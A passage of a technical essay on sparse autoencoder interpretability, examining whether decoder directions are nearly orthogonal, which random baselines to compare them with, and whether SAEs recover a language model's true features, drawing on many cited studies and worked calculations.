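The mean overlap is large only if most directions point partly the same way, because otherwise positive and negative overlaps cancel. The variance and the mean absolute overlap avoid this cancelling. But each latent is compared with 16,383 others, nearly all unrelated to it, so the few that are close barely affect either measure.

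Average overlaps can hide near-duplicate directions. Suppose 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions are random except that each has a twin with which it overlaps by 0.9. The mean absolute overlap is 0.0167, compared with 0.0166 if all the directions were random, and the root-mean-square overlap is 0.0220, compared with 0.0208. The twins are much easier to detect in a histogram of each latent's largest overlap with any other latent. Every value is then at least 0.9, while the typical value for random directions is about 0.08.

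Looking only for the largest positive overlap misses latents that point in opposite directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions in both the encoder and the decoder, and therefore records each latent's largest absolute overlap. Reporting the highest and lowest values separately is better still, because negative overlaps disrupt a ReLU readout much less than positive ones.

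The last summary statistic is the tail, the share of pairs whose overlap exceeds some threshold. Tails and nearest neighbours depend on the width and the number of latents, so each dictionary needs to be compared with the same number of random directions in a space of the same width. The values below are calculated from the distribution of overlaps between random directions.

| Random directions | Standard deviation | Typical nearest neighbour | Largest overlap of any pair |
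|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 in 2,304 dimensions (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.021 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 262,144 in 2,304 dimensions (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.021 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 16,384 in 3,584 dimensions (Gemma 2 9B) | 0.017 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 24,576 in 768 dimensions (GPT-2 small) | 0.036 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

### What the measurements show

Trained dictionaries have turned out less orthogonal than random directions. Thomas Walker's undated blog post *Feature Geometry* compares the two in all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 latents. Walker assumed that a well-trained model would spread its directions evenly to minimise interference, and counted the pairs with overlaps beyond ±0.1. The dictionaries had more such pairs than the random set. The excess, which Walker interprets as clustering, was small in the first and last layers and largest in the middle ones.

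This test is very sensitive. If every latent had one neighbour beyond ±0.1 and all other pairs were random, the tail would contain about forty times the roughly 200 pairs expected by chance, but still less than 0.01% of all pairs. So a heavy tail is compatible with the geometric claim that most pairs are nearly orthogonal. Walker also doesn't mention removing dead latents.

Walker then compared the original Gemma 2 9B with Google's instruction-tuned version at layers 9, 20 and 31. In the tuned version, the directions were slightly less evenly spread at layers 9 and 31 but much more so at layer 20. The threshold of 0.1 is stricter for this model because it is wider, and a random set of directions at that width would usually contain no pair beyond the threshold. Tail sizes can therefore be compared between the two versions of Gemma 2 9B, but not with the narrower model.

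Michaud and colleagues looked for latents that crowd along a curved feature, which would have overlaps close to 1. They plotted the nearest-neighbour distribution for several Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It lay well above the random one, but apart from the dead near-duplicates, few latents had a neighbour with an overlap close to 1.

One researcher posted a broader comparison in an online discussion, using an SAE that Joseph Bloom had trained on layer 10 of GPT-2 small. The nearest neighbours were again much closer than they would be among random directions. So were the tenth-nearest and hundredth-nearest, for which random directions give overlaps of about 0.12 and 0.10. Near-duplicates or small groups of related latents can't explain this, because a latent would need to be related to a hundred others, so something must be raising overlaps throughout the dictionary.

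The replication, which applied an SAE to the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer model, gave a similar result. A reader measured the overlaps between latents that fire on more than one token in 10,000 and found a mean of 0.0026 and a variance of 0.002. Random directions would have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.0005, so the typical overlap was twice as large as expected by chance. Excluding latents that depend on only a few neurons did not change the result.

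The measured overlap also depends on the SAE's settings. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained many SAEs on the same layers while varying L0, and computed the mean absolute overlap of each dictionary. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the means in their plot range from roughly 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.0166 for random directions. The mean was lowest near an L0 of 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs, and it rose steeply when L0 was very low. They suggest that an SAE with the wrong L0 blends correlated features into single latents, which raises the mean overlap because it affects most latents at once. They warn that some of the curves have a broad, flat minimum, so the measure is better for ruling out bad values of L0 than for finding the best one. A mean overlap of 0.03 therefore describes a particular dictionary rather than layer 12 itself,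 since another dictionary trained on the same activations may have a mean of 0.02.

Newer dictionaries exist, but measurements of their overlaps are scarce. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Google's Gemma Scope 2, released in 2025, covers the whole Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) used a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 9 of the smallest model, whose activations have 640 dimensions. Its simulation required nearly orthogonal directions, so the paper selected them one by one, keeping only those whose overlaps with each other stayed below 0.2. If the dictionary's directions were random, only about 45 of their 134 million pairs would have overlaps beyond ±0.2, so the selection would hardly have been needed. The paper does not describe the overlaps in the full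 dictionary.

### Matching the shape of the activations

The comparisons above all use isotropic random directions, meaning that every direction is equally likely. Activations, however, vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and decoder directions have to follow this pattern to reconstruct them. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) points out that an isotropic vector is almost certain to be nearly orthogonal to the region where activations lie, whereas a decoder direction lies in that region by construction. Directions that share a smaller region overlap more by chance than isotropic directions do.

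The size of the effect depends on the covariance matrix C, which records how the activations vary around their mean. Let λ₁, …, λₘ be its eigenvalues, the variances along its principal axes. For random directions drawn with this covariance, the mean squared overlap is approximately

Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)²

If the eigenvalues are all equal, this is 1/m, as before. If not, it is larger, and its reciprocal acts as an effective dimension. Suppose half of the variance at width 2,304 lies in 100 dimensions and the rest is spread evenly over the others. The effective dimension is then 383, the typical overlap is 0.051 instead of 0.021, and the typical nearest neighbour has an overlap of about 0.2 instead of 0.08. Compared with an isotropic set, these directions would look strongly clustered, even though they have no clusters and no related features.

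A smaller effective dimension could explain many of these results. Random directions with an effective dimension of 500, about a quarter of the 2,048 neurons, would have the same variance of 0.002 as the one-layer model. A smaller effective dimension also raises overlaps everywhere, which would explain why the excess in GPT-2 small extends to the hundredth neighbour.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) confirms that GPT-2's dictionaries are far from isotropic. For SAEs with 24,576 latents at each of the 12 layers, it computes the matrix (m/n)VVᵀ − I, where I is the identity matrix. The norm of this matrix is its largest absolute eigenvalue, which is 0 for directions that fill the space evenly and about 0.4 for random ones. The reported values range from 10 to 55. The paper labels them as the norm of the Gram matrix, but that norm can't be below 32 for a dictionary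 of this size, so they are probably norms of the deviation from evenness. At 55, a single axis would carry 56 times its even share, which alone would raise the typical overlap from 0.036 to about 0.08.

A fairer null model draws random directions using the covariance of the model's activations. The covariance matrix C is computed from activations at the layer the SAE was trained on, after subtracting their mean. Each random direction starts as a vector of m independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying this vector by the matrix square root of C gives it covariance C, and the result is rescaled to length one. A set contains as many random directions as the dictionary has live latents, and is summarized in the same way as the dictionary. Comparing several such sets shows how much the summaries vary by chance.

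Studies of how strongly a model reacts when someone pushes its activations in a given direction use similar controls. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) replaces isotropic pushes with differences between two random vectors that have the mean and covariance of real activations, and also with differences between two real activations. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses differences between activations from unrelated prompts and calls them its most stringent non-feature baseline. Differences between real activations also preserve aspects of the activations' shape that a covariance matrix leaves out. But if the linear representation hypothesis is right, each difference is itself a mixture of features, so this baseline is not feature-free, and two differences that share a feature overlap for that reason.

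Which covariance to match is less obvious. Frequent and strong features dominate the covariance of the activations, whereas a dictionary lists each latent once, whether it fires on every second token or on one in 100,000. Random directions drawn with the activations' covariance may therefore overlap more than the dictionary's directions do, even if the dictionary has many close pairs. The alternative is to match the covariance of the decoder directions. The null set then has almost the same mean squared overlap as the dictionary by construction, so only the nearest neighbours and the tails of the overlap distribution remain to be compared. If those also match, the covariance of the decoder directions is enough to explain the dictionary's closest pairs.

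A null model can also err the other way, with random overlaps that are too large. For its tests of steering vectors, *SteerCheck* (2026) draws one family of random directions from the eight principal axes with the largest variance. Random directions in eight dimensions typically overlap by 0.35, so any dictionary would look nearly orthogonal by comparison.

Agreement with the isotropic null wouldn't settle much either, because the overlaps may just reflect how the SAE was initialized. Training usually starts from random decoder directions, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs that reconstruct well although their decoder directions barely moved during training.

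### Why whitening settles nothing

Researchers can also correct the vectors instead of the null model, by whitening them. Whitening rescales the space along its principal axes until the vectors vary equally in all directions. Researchers then measure the angles in the new coordinates, where almost any set of vectors looks nearly orthogonal.

Two unit vectors u and v with an overlap of 0.9 form two sides of a rhombus. Its long diagonal, u + v, has squared length 3.8, and its short diagonal, u − v, has squared length 0.2. Whitening shrinks the long diagonal and stretches the short one until they are equal, which makes the rhombus a square and the two vectors exactly orthogonal. The result is the same for any starting overlap other than 1 or −1.

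The same happens with up to m vectors in m dimensions, provided that none is a linear combination of the others. With more than m vectors, exact orthogonality is impossible, but whitening still turns the set into a tight frame. For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, this puts the root-mean-square overlap near the theoretical minimum of 0.0193, if the whitened vectors have similar lengths. Because this would happen whether or not the directions were meaningful, the average overlap after whitening is not evidence about them. Nearest-neighbour overlaps still provide some information, since very close pairs can survive whitening in a set of this size.

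This has already caused confusion in research on concept directions. One proposed method whitens concept vectors with the covariance of the vectors a model uses to compute its output tokens, then measures the angles between them. Related concepts, such as an animal category and its members, are then at right angles, as the theory predicts. But critics who repeated the analysis found similar right angles between joy and sadness, which one would expect to be opposites, and among categories they had filled with random objects. The same pattern appeared with output vectors from an untrained model.

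Rescaling activations before training an SAE causes a milder version of the problem. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024), for instance, normalised its data to zero mean and unit variance. If each coordinate gets its own scaling factor, the angles between decoder directions differ from those in the original space, so researchers have to undo the scaling before computing overlaps.

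Whitened overlaps help describe how well the best linear readout could separate features that vary independently, which is a different question from how the model has arranged them. The readout with the smallest squared error takes the inner product of the activation with C⁻¹wᵢ instead of wᵢ, so the interference between features depends on their whitened overlaps.

### The encoder's side

An SAE reads features with its encoder, so an overlap between two decoder directions causes interference only if the encoder direction for one feature also responds to the other. Suppose two decoder directions in a plane are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), with an overlap of 0.5. An encoder direction of (1, −0.58) has an inner product of 1 with the first and 0 with the second, so it reads the first feature without interference. But it is about 15% longer than the first decoder direction and amplifies noise accordingly.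 Its cosine similarity with that decoder direction is 0.87.

Real encoder directions differ from their decoder directions by more than that. In the replication, the median cosine similarity between the two was 0.5, excluding very rare latents. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports averages of about 0.8 across most layers of Gemma 2 9B and about 0.55 in the early ones. The values for Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, are well below those for Gemma at every depth.

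To measure interference within a dictionary, one can compute for every pair

rᵢⱼ = (eᵢ·vⱼ) / (eᵢ·vᵢ)

rᵢⱼ is the error in latent i's reading when latent j contributes with strength 1, before the threshold removes small values. Unlike the overlap, it isn't symmetric. In the example above, r₁₂ is 0 although the overlap is 0.5. The nearest-neighbour histogram of the rᵢⱼ can therefore differ considerably from that of the decoder overlaps, and comparing the two shows how much of the overlap the encoder has learned to compensate for.

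Decoder directions are the ones to measure when asking where features lie, because encoder directions can overlap much more. In the replication, nearly all the rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction, with 97.5% having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the average, but their decoder directions varied widely. Measuring only the encoder would have turned up thousands of near-duplicates. One reader suggested that these latents were dying and had converged on the encoder direction that made them fire least.

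Encoder and decoder directions agree better for ordinary latents. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched Gemma Scope latents with those of another SAE, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. Most latents with a close match by one direction also had a close match by the other, though a smaller group matched different latents depending on which direction was used. Even a latent with the right decoder direction may not work properly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes such latents that almost never fire because other latents outcompete them for activation.

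### Counting only latents that fire together

Only active latents interfere, so on an input with 100 active latents, 4,950 of the dictionary's 134 million pairs can interfere. But the plain histogram gives every pair equal weight.

O'Neill and colleagues provide the ingredients for a better weighting, although they used them to find groups of related latents. They trained SAEs on numerical representations of 425,000 scientific abstracts and counted, for each pair of latents, the number of abstracts on which both were active. Call this count Cᵢⱼ. A weighted measure of overlap is then

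√( Σ Cᵢⱼ (vᵢ·vⱼ)² / Σ Cᵢⱼ )

with both sums running over all pairs. It is the root-mean-square overlap that an active latent meets among its actual companions. To judge whether the value is high, shuffle the decoder directions among the latents while leaving the counts alone, and compute it again. If the real value is higher, latents that fire together overlap more than latents in general. If it is lower, the dictionary puts its overlaps where they do little harm.

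The weighting can matter for groups like those O'Neill and colleagues found, which typically had one general latent and several specific ones. The general latent often fired with each of the specific ones, but the specific ones seldom fired with each other. In the two smaller astronomy dictionaries, general-specific pairs fired together about 11 times as often as specific-specific pairs. In computer science, the ratio was between 1.2 and 3.5. So if two specific latents are close neighbours, the plain histogram may show an overlap that rarely causes interference.

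A low weighted overlap may still reflect how the SAE selects latents more than it reflects the model's geometry, because a sparsity limit discourages the SAE from activating two nearly parallel latents together.

### The squared-length check

Interference has another visible effect, on the length of the reconstruction. Leaving out the offset c, the reconstruction is Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ, and its squared length is

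‖Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ‖² = Σᵢ zᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ zᵢzⱼ (vᵢ·vⱼ)

If the active directions are orthogonal, the second sum is zero and the squared length equals the sum of the squared latent values, as in Pythagoras' theorem. Any difference between the two comes from overlaps between latents that are active together, weighted by how strongly those latents are active.

The check mainly detects overlaps that share a sign. Suppose 100 latents are active at strength 1, so the first sum is 100. With random overlaps at width 2,304, the second sum is typically about 3 in size, because positive and negative terms nearly cancel. But if the overlaps average 0.01, the second sum is 99 and the squared length doubles. The mean of 0.0026 from the one-layer model would increase it by about a quarter. A dictionary with many large overlaps of both signs can still pass the check, because those overlaps can also cancel.

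Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*. They define the quasi-orthogonality ε of a dictionary as the largest absolute overlap between its directions, and prove that the squared length differs from the sum of squared latent values by at most ε(n − 1) times that sum. They then plot the length of the activation vector against the length of the vector of latent values for 1,000 text sequences, using SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2. Points far from the diagonal indicate latents that are too strong or too weak for the activation they rebuild.

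The theorem's bound is too loose to be informative about overlaps. It allows for interference between all n latents, although at most k are active, so n − 1 could be replaced by k − 1. Without that change, the Welch bound implies that ε(n − 1) is at least 1 whenever there are more directions than dimensions, as in superposition. The theorem then gives no upper limit on the latent values.

The bound also implies a minimum ε for each input, which is the relative difference between the activation's squared length and the sum of squared latent values, divided by n − 1. Lee and colleagues use this minimum as a score for SAEs. If the squared length is twice the sum in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the score is 0.00006, although the largest overlap among any 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions is at least 0.0193. The score is therefore useless as an estimate of overlap, but it can still rank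 inputs, or layers whose dictionaries have the same size. Its ranking of layers differed from the ranking by reconstruction error. Because the score uses the length of the original activation, it mixes overlaps with reconstruction errors and the offset. Using the length of Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ instead avoids this.

Lee and colleagues also compare ε directly with a limit from the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, √(20 ln(n)/m), which is 0.29 for 16,384 latents in Gemma 2 2B and 0.51 for 24,576 in GPT-2 small. They report that trained decoders often exceed this limit and conclude that such decoders can be highly unreliable. That conclusion doesn't follow, because one close pair among millions is enough to exceed the limit, and the lemma only shows that a more orthogonal set of directions exists. A model that stores related features in overlapping directions need not use that set, and if it doesn't, a faithful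 dictionary would exceed the limit too.

They then built the check into an SAE that activates latents until the norm of the latent vector matches the norm of the activation, with an extra loss term that encourages the match. This SAE reconstructed activations better than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on two of the three GPT-2 layers for which they highlight results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that the design seems to produce a much higher L0 than most researchers consider practical. Its dictionaries also can't be used as evidence that the model's own directions are nearly orthogonal, because the loss already favors dictionaries that pass the check.

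## Can a dictionary work well without finding the model's features?

Since SAE training usually starts from random, nearly orthogonal directions, a dictionary that learned little would seem to confirm the geometric claim. Researchers normally judge whether a dictionary has learned anything by checking that it reconstructs activations accurately, that its latents respond to recognisable things, and that editing the latents changes the model's behaviour as expected. Several experiments have tested whether a dictionary can do well on these checks with the wrong decoder directions.

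You can't detect such a failure from the overlaps alone. As one control, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) shuffles a trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents. Each latent then detects one thing but adds the direction for another, so the SAE no longer reconstructs its inputs properly. The overlap histogram stays the same because the set of directions hasn't changed.

### Tests with known directions

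In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations that follow the superposition hypothesis exactly. They drew 3,200 feature directions at random in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them, with strengths near 1. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. To measure recovery, they compared each true direction with the closest decoder direction. If the decoder directions were random, the closest would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.34 to the true direction.

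Explained variance, the R² for the whole activation, was the measure of reconstruction. When every feature was equally frequent, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. (A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct activations from its first few latents alone, which pushes general features to the front of the dictionary.) The BatchTopK SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

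In a second version, the most frequent features appeared on about one input in 16 and the rarest on one in 300,000. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Dictionaries that explain the same share of the variance can therefore recover very different shares of the features.

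These artificial activations are more crowded than a language model's are likely to be. The typical interference is √(20/100), or about 0.45, compared with 0.21 in the earlier example of 100 active features at width 2,304. A reader given the true directions and a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly mark around 400 absent features as active on every input. Even sparse optimisation needs a width of about 100 × C, and the width here is 100, so it would work only if the constant C were no larger than 1. TopK's success therefore shows that an SAE can learn the directions even where no simple reader could reliably identify which features are active.

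*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. This gives a typical interference of 0.21, the same as in the Gemma example. Some features are much more frequent than others, some tend to occur together, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if its general one is. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because a real model probably has more features than any dictionary trained on it has latents.

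No design found the features perfectly. The best, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 score of about 0.88, where F1 combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects. Classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contained linearly readable information about more than five times as many features as dimensions, and the SAEs failed to extract all of it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the shortcomings of SAEs on language models do not necessarily mean that the linear representation hypothesis is false.

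Their clearest case of good reconstruction without recovery is the matching pursuit SAE. It picks one latent at a time, subtracts its contribution from the activation, and chooses the next latent to fit the remainder. It explained more variance than any other design, but its decoder directions matched the true ones poorly. When the researchers crowded the same features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery fell. The directions overlapped more, which gave the flexible encoder more ways to rebuild an activation from the wrong latents. The stronger encoder found fewer of the true features, which supports Bricken and colleagues' choice of a simple encoder, though for a different reason from theirs.

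Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark. The recovery column gives the mean cosine similarity between true directions and their closest decoder directions. For a few thousand random directions, this would be about 0.13.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| TopK | 100 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
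| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka SAEs came last here but recovered features best in the experiments of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, which used data from the same generator. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's lead to its strict limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. That may be part of the reason, but the conflicting Matryoshka results suggest that how a dictionary is trained matters at least as much as its design. A low score in a synthetic test is therefore weak evidence that a published dictionary of the same design has failed.

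### When activations determine the directions

Some activations don't contain enough information to identify the feature directions. For example, two features might have perpendicular directions in a plane. If both are always active, with normally distributed strengths of equal variance, the activations form a cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Every pair of perpendicular directions in the plane then fits equally well, however much data there is. If each feature is instead active on one input in a hundred, independently of the other, about 99.5% of the nonzero activations lie exactly along one of the two feature directions, which makes the directions easy to see.

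Features must also occur in enough different combinations for a dictionary to recover them. Two features that always appear together with the same relative strength contribute one fixed direction to the activation, so a dictionary can recover only their weighted sum. Korznikov and colleagues cite older work showing that dictionary learning is computationally hard in general and that weak assumptions don't guarantee a unique answer.

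The dictionary also needs enough latents and a tight enough limit on how many can be active at once. An SAE with fewer latents than there are features can reduce its error by making some latents mixtures of several features. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Mohamed Bal trained a toy model like those of Elhage and colleagues to compress 32 features into eight dimensions. The model represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the model's activations.

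| Latents allowed per input | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

Reconstruction improved about thirtyfold while feature recovery collapsed. In eight dimensions, a well-spread dictionary can rebuild any vector from at most eight latents, so once the limit on active latents exceeds eight, reconstruction can be good even if the decoder directions are unrelated to the features. Language-model SAEs are far from that extreme, since 160 active latents is a small fraction of 2,304 dimensions. But raising L0 loosens the constraint in the same way, which is one reason explained variance is a poor guide to choosing L0.

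### Random directions on real activations

Nobody can directly check whether an SAE has recovered a language model's features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose training was restricted. They used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, and trained on 500 million tokens. In the frozen-decoder control, the decoder directions keep their random starting values and the encoder learns as usual. In the frozen-encoder control, the encoder directions stay random, so a random projection determines what each latent responds to, and only its threshold and decoder direction can adapt. In the nearly frozen control, each decoder direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

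They scored the SAEs on four tasks. The first was explained variance. The second was how well the best single latent, or the best five, could classify texts by properties such as language or sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. To test interpretability, they had one language model describe what a latent responds to and another use the description to predict which texts activate it. The last task was causal editing, where a learned mask copies selected latent values from, for example, "Tokyo" to "Paris". This edit should change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leave the language as French, and the score averages these two kinds of success.

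The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Best latent | Best five | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
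| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the nearly frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these tasks don't guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs.

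But their claim that the controls "match" trained SAEs is too strong. Across 30 comparisons, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in every one, classified better in 21 and edited better in 20. With three runs each, the tests could have missed smaller differences.

It helps to work out what an explained variance of 0.43 means for random directions. Suppose an activation x has length one, and the SAE selects the 160 of 73,728 random directions that overlap with it most. The squared overlap of a random direction averages 1/m, but for the top 160 it averages about 10/m. Let S be the sum of these 160 squared overlaps, which comes to 160 × 10/2,304, or about 0.69. If each selected direction is weighted by its overlap, the sum has a component of length S along x and a perpendicular error whose squared length is also about S. With the best overall scaling, the explained share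 is

S² / (S² + S) = S / (1 + S) ≈ 0.41

This calculation assumes nothing about x, so it would give the same result for noise. For the Llama dictionaries it gives 0.30, close to the measured values of 0.27 and 0.29. Isotropic frozen decoders therefore reconstruct real activations about as well as they would noise, and an explained variance of 0.85 should be compared with a baseline of roughly 0.4, not 0. Drawing the frozen directions with the covariance of the activations raised the score by another 0.14. Most of what a trained dictionary explains could therefore come from its size and the overall shape of the activations.

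The classification scores are weak evidence about the decoder because they depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. In the frozen-decoder control, the encoder was still free to learn, and the high scores show that latents can be useful detectors even if their decoder directions are meaningless. The interpretability score has the same limitation. A test of the geometric claim uses only decoder directions, so a high score on either measure doesn't make the test more trustworthy.

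Causal editing does involve the decoder, but an edit that does nothing already scores about 0.5, because it leaves everything else intact even though it fails to change the country. One covariance-matched control on Llama collapsed, with an explained variance of 0, and still scored 0.485. The fully trained SAEs reached only 0.53 on Llama and 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma, so the similar scores of the controls there are uninformative. At layer 12, where editing worked, the frozen decoder achieved only about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain over doing nothing, while the nearly frozen decoder achieved all of it.

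### How much a nearly frozen direction can learn

The nearly frozen control sounds as if it barely learns, but a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of room. A direction at that limit can be written as

v = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is its random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to r. If training turns u towards a feature, the decoder direction ends up with an overlap of about 0.6 with that feature, whereas the closest of 73,728 random directions would have an overlap of only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given feature direction exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That is correct, but it doesn't rule out learning a substantial part of every feature.

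The paper's results with tighter limits suggest that the learned component matters. At a minimum cosine similarity of 0.95, this component can be at most 0.31 long. Explained variance was still 0.69, up from 0.43 for the isotropic frozen decoder, and the causal editing score rose from 0.56 to 0.68. A small learned component accounts for much of the performance, so the nearly frozen SAE is better described as having noisy directions than random ones.

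This noise makes measured overlaps much too small. The random parts of two such directions are nearly orthogonal to each other and to the learned parts, so the overlap between the directions is about 0.36 times the overlap between their learned parts. Two features with an overlap of 0.5 would appear to overlap by only 0.18, and near-duplicates with an overlap of 0.9 would appear to overlap by only 0.32. A dictionary that had learned every feature this imperfectly would reconstruct well and perform just as well in causal editing, but it would make the model's features look much more orthogonal than they are.

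The evidence that ordinary SAEs stay this close to their starting point covers only the beginning of training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE explained 0.80 of the variance, against 0.86 at the end, and most decoder directions had barely moved. After 10%, cosine similarities with the starting directions were still concentrated near 0.8. The directions may have kept moving during the remaining 90%, even though reconstruction could improve only a little. In the measurements on Gemma 2 and GPT-2, trained dictionaries had more large overlaps than isotropic random directions, so training must have moved them to some extent. Anyone who trains an SAE can measure how far its directions moved by saving the starting directions and comparing them with the final ones.

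### Control of a known circuit

An earlier experiment separated learned directions from random ones more clearly. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used a task that previous work had traced to specific attention heads in GPT-2 small. The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". The computation in these heads depends on the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

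Makelov and colleagues first built a reference dictionary from labelled examples. The direction for "the other name is Mary" was the average activation over all sentences with that property, minus the overall average. Swapping one of these directions for another changed the model's answer as intended in more than 80% of cases. They then tested whether SAEs could make the same edits by adding or removing at most two, four or six latents. SAEs trained on sentences from the task could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name to be predicted.

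When Makelov and colleagues repeated this with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values, the SAEs did much worse, so the learned directions gave a degree of control that random ones didn't. But the usual kind of SAE, trained on general web text, did no better than the frozen ones and often needed 32 or more latents to have any noticeable effect. These SAEs hadn't been tuned thoroughly, and later dictionaries are much larger. Still, the result supports learned directions over random ones only for SAEs trained on the narrow task.

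This test is stricter than the one with Paris and Tokyo because it limits how many latents an edit can change. With enough latents, even random directions add up to most of an activation, so replacing them is nearly the same as replacing the whole activation. An edit to a few latents works only if those latents point mostly along the attribute being edited. Edits with fully frozen decoders work poorly in both experiments. Makelov and colleagues didn't test nearly frozen decoders, which might well do poorly with so few latents because their directions are partly random.

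### A direction can match while its latent stays silent

Bal tested whether a latent with the right decoder direction also responds to its feature. For each of the 22 well-represented features in the toy model, Bal selected the latent whose decoder direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to the feature, presented the feature alone, and recorded whether the latent became active. Bal then set the latent to zero to see whether the feature's output fell, and forced the latent on to see whether the output rose.

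The abstract reports that up to 77% of recovered features in a poorly trained SAE had a latent that never responded. That figure is 17 of all 22 matched features, and only one of those 17 had passed the required cosine similarity of 0.90. In a repeat with stricter numerical settings, 3 of 18 recovered features had a silent latent in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one. These results may not be stable, because the poor SAE's setting of 13 latents per input recovered 18 features in the repeat but about 2 of 22 on average in the earlier runs.

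The latents in the repeat were silent because the toy model had stored some features in opposite directions. In the good SAE, feature 8 matched a latent with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.9997, but that latent represented feature 1, which pointed the opposite way. Since latent values can't be negative, the latent never responded to feature 8. Forcing it to a negative value did produce feature 8 in the output, so its direction was usable even though the latent couldn't detect the feature.

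All five silent latents in the repeat belonged to opposite pairs like this one. Signed cosine similarity would not have counted the matched features as recovered through those latents. To rebuild feature 8, the SAE must have used other latents that point at least partly its way, but the audit didn't look for them. The finding is therefore more about unsigned cosine similarity than about SAEs in general. It also applies to overlap histograms. If someone removes "duplicate" directions by absolute cosine similarity, or counts one direction for both features, the overlap of −1 disappears from the histogram and 30 opposite pairs look like 30 perfectly orthogonal features.

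Bal also tried the method on an SAE for GPT-2 small, using directions estimated from a few example sentences for each of 83 concepts. Only seven concepts matched a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those latents never responded. One decoder direction was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It may represent something the example sentences for those concepts shared, such as a technical style. If so, the problem is in how the concept directions were estimated, and not necessarily in the dictionary.

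### Untrained models and clusters

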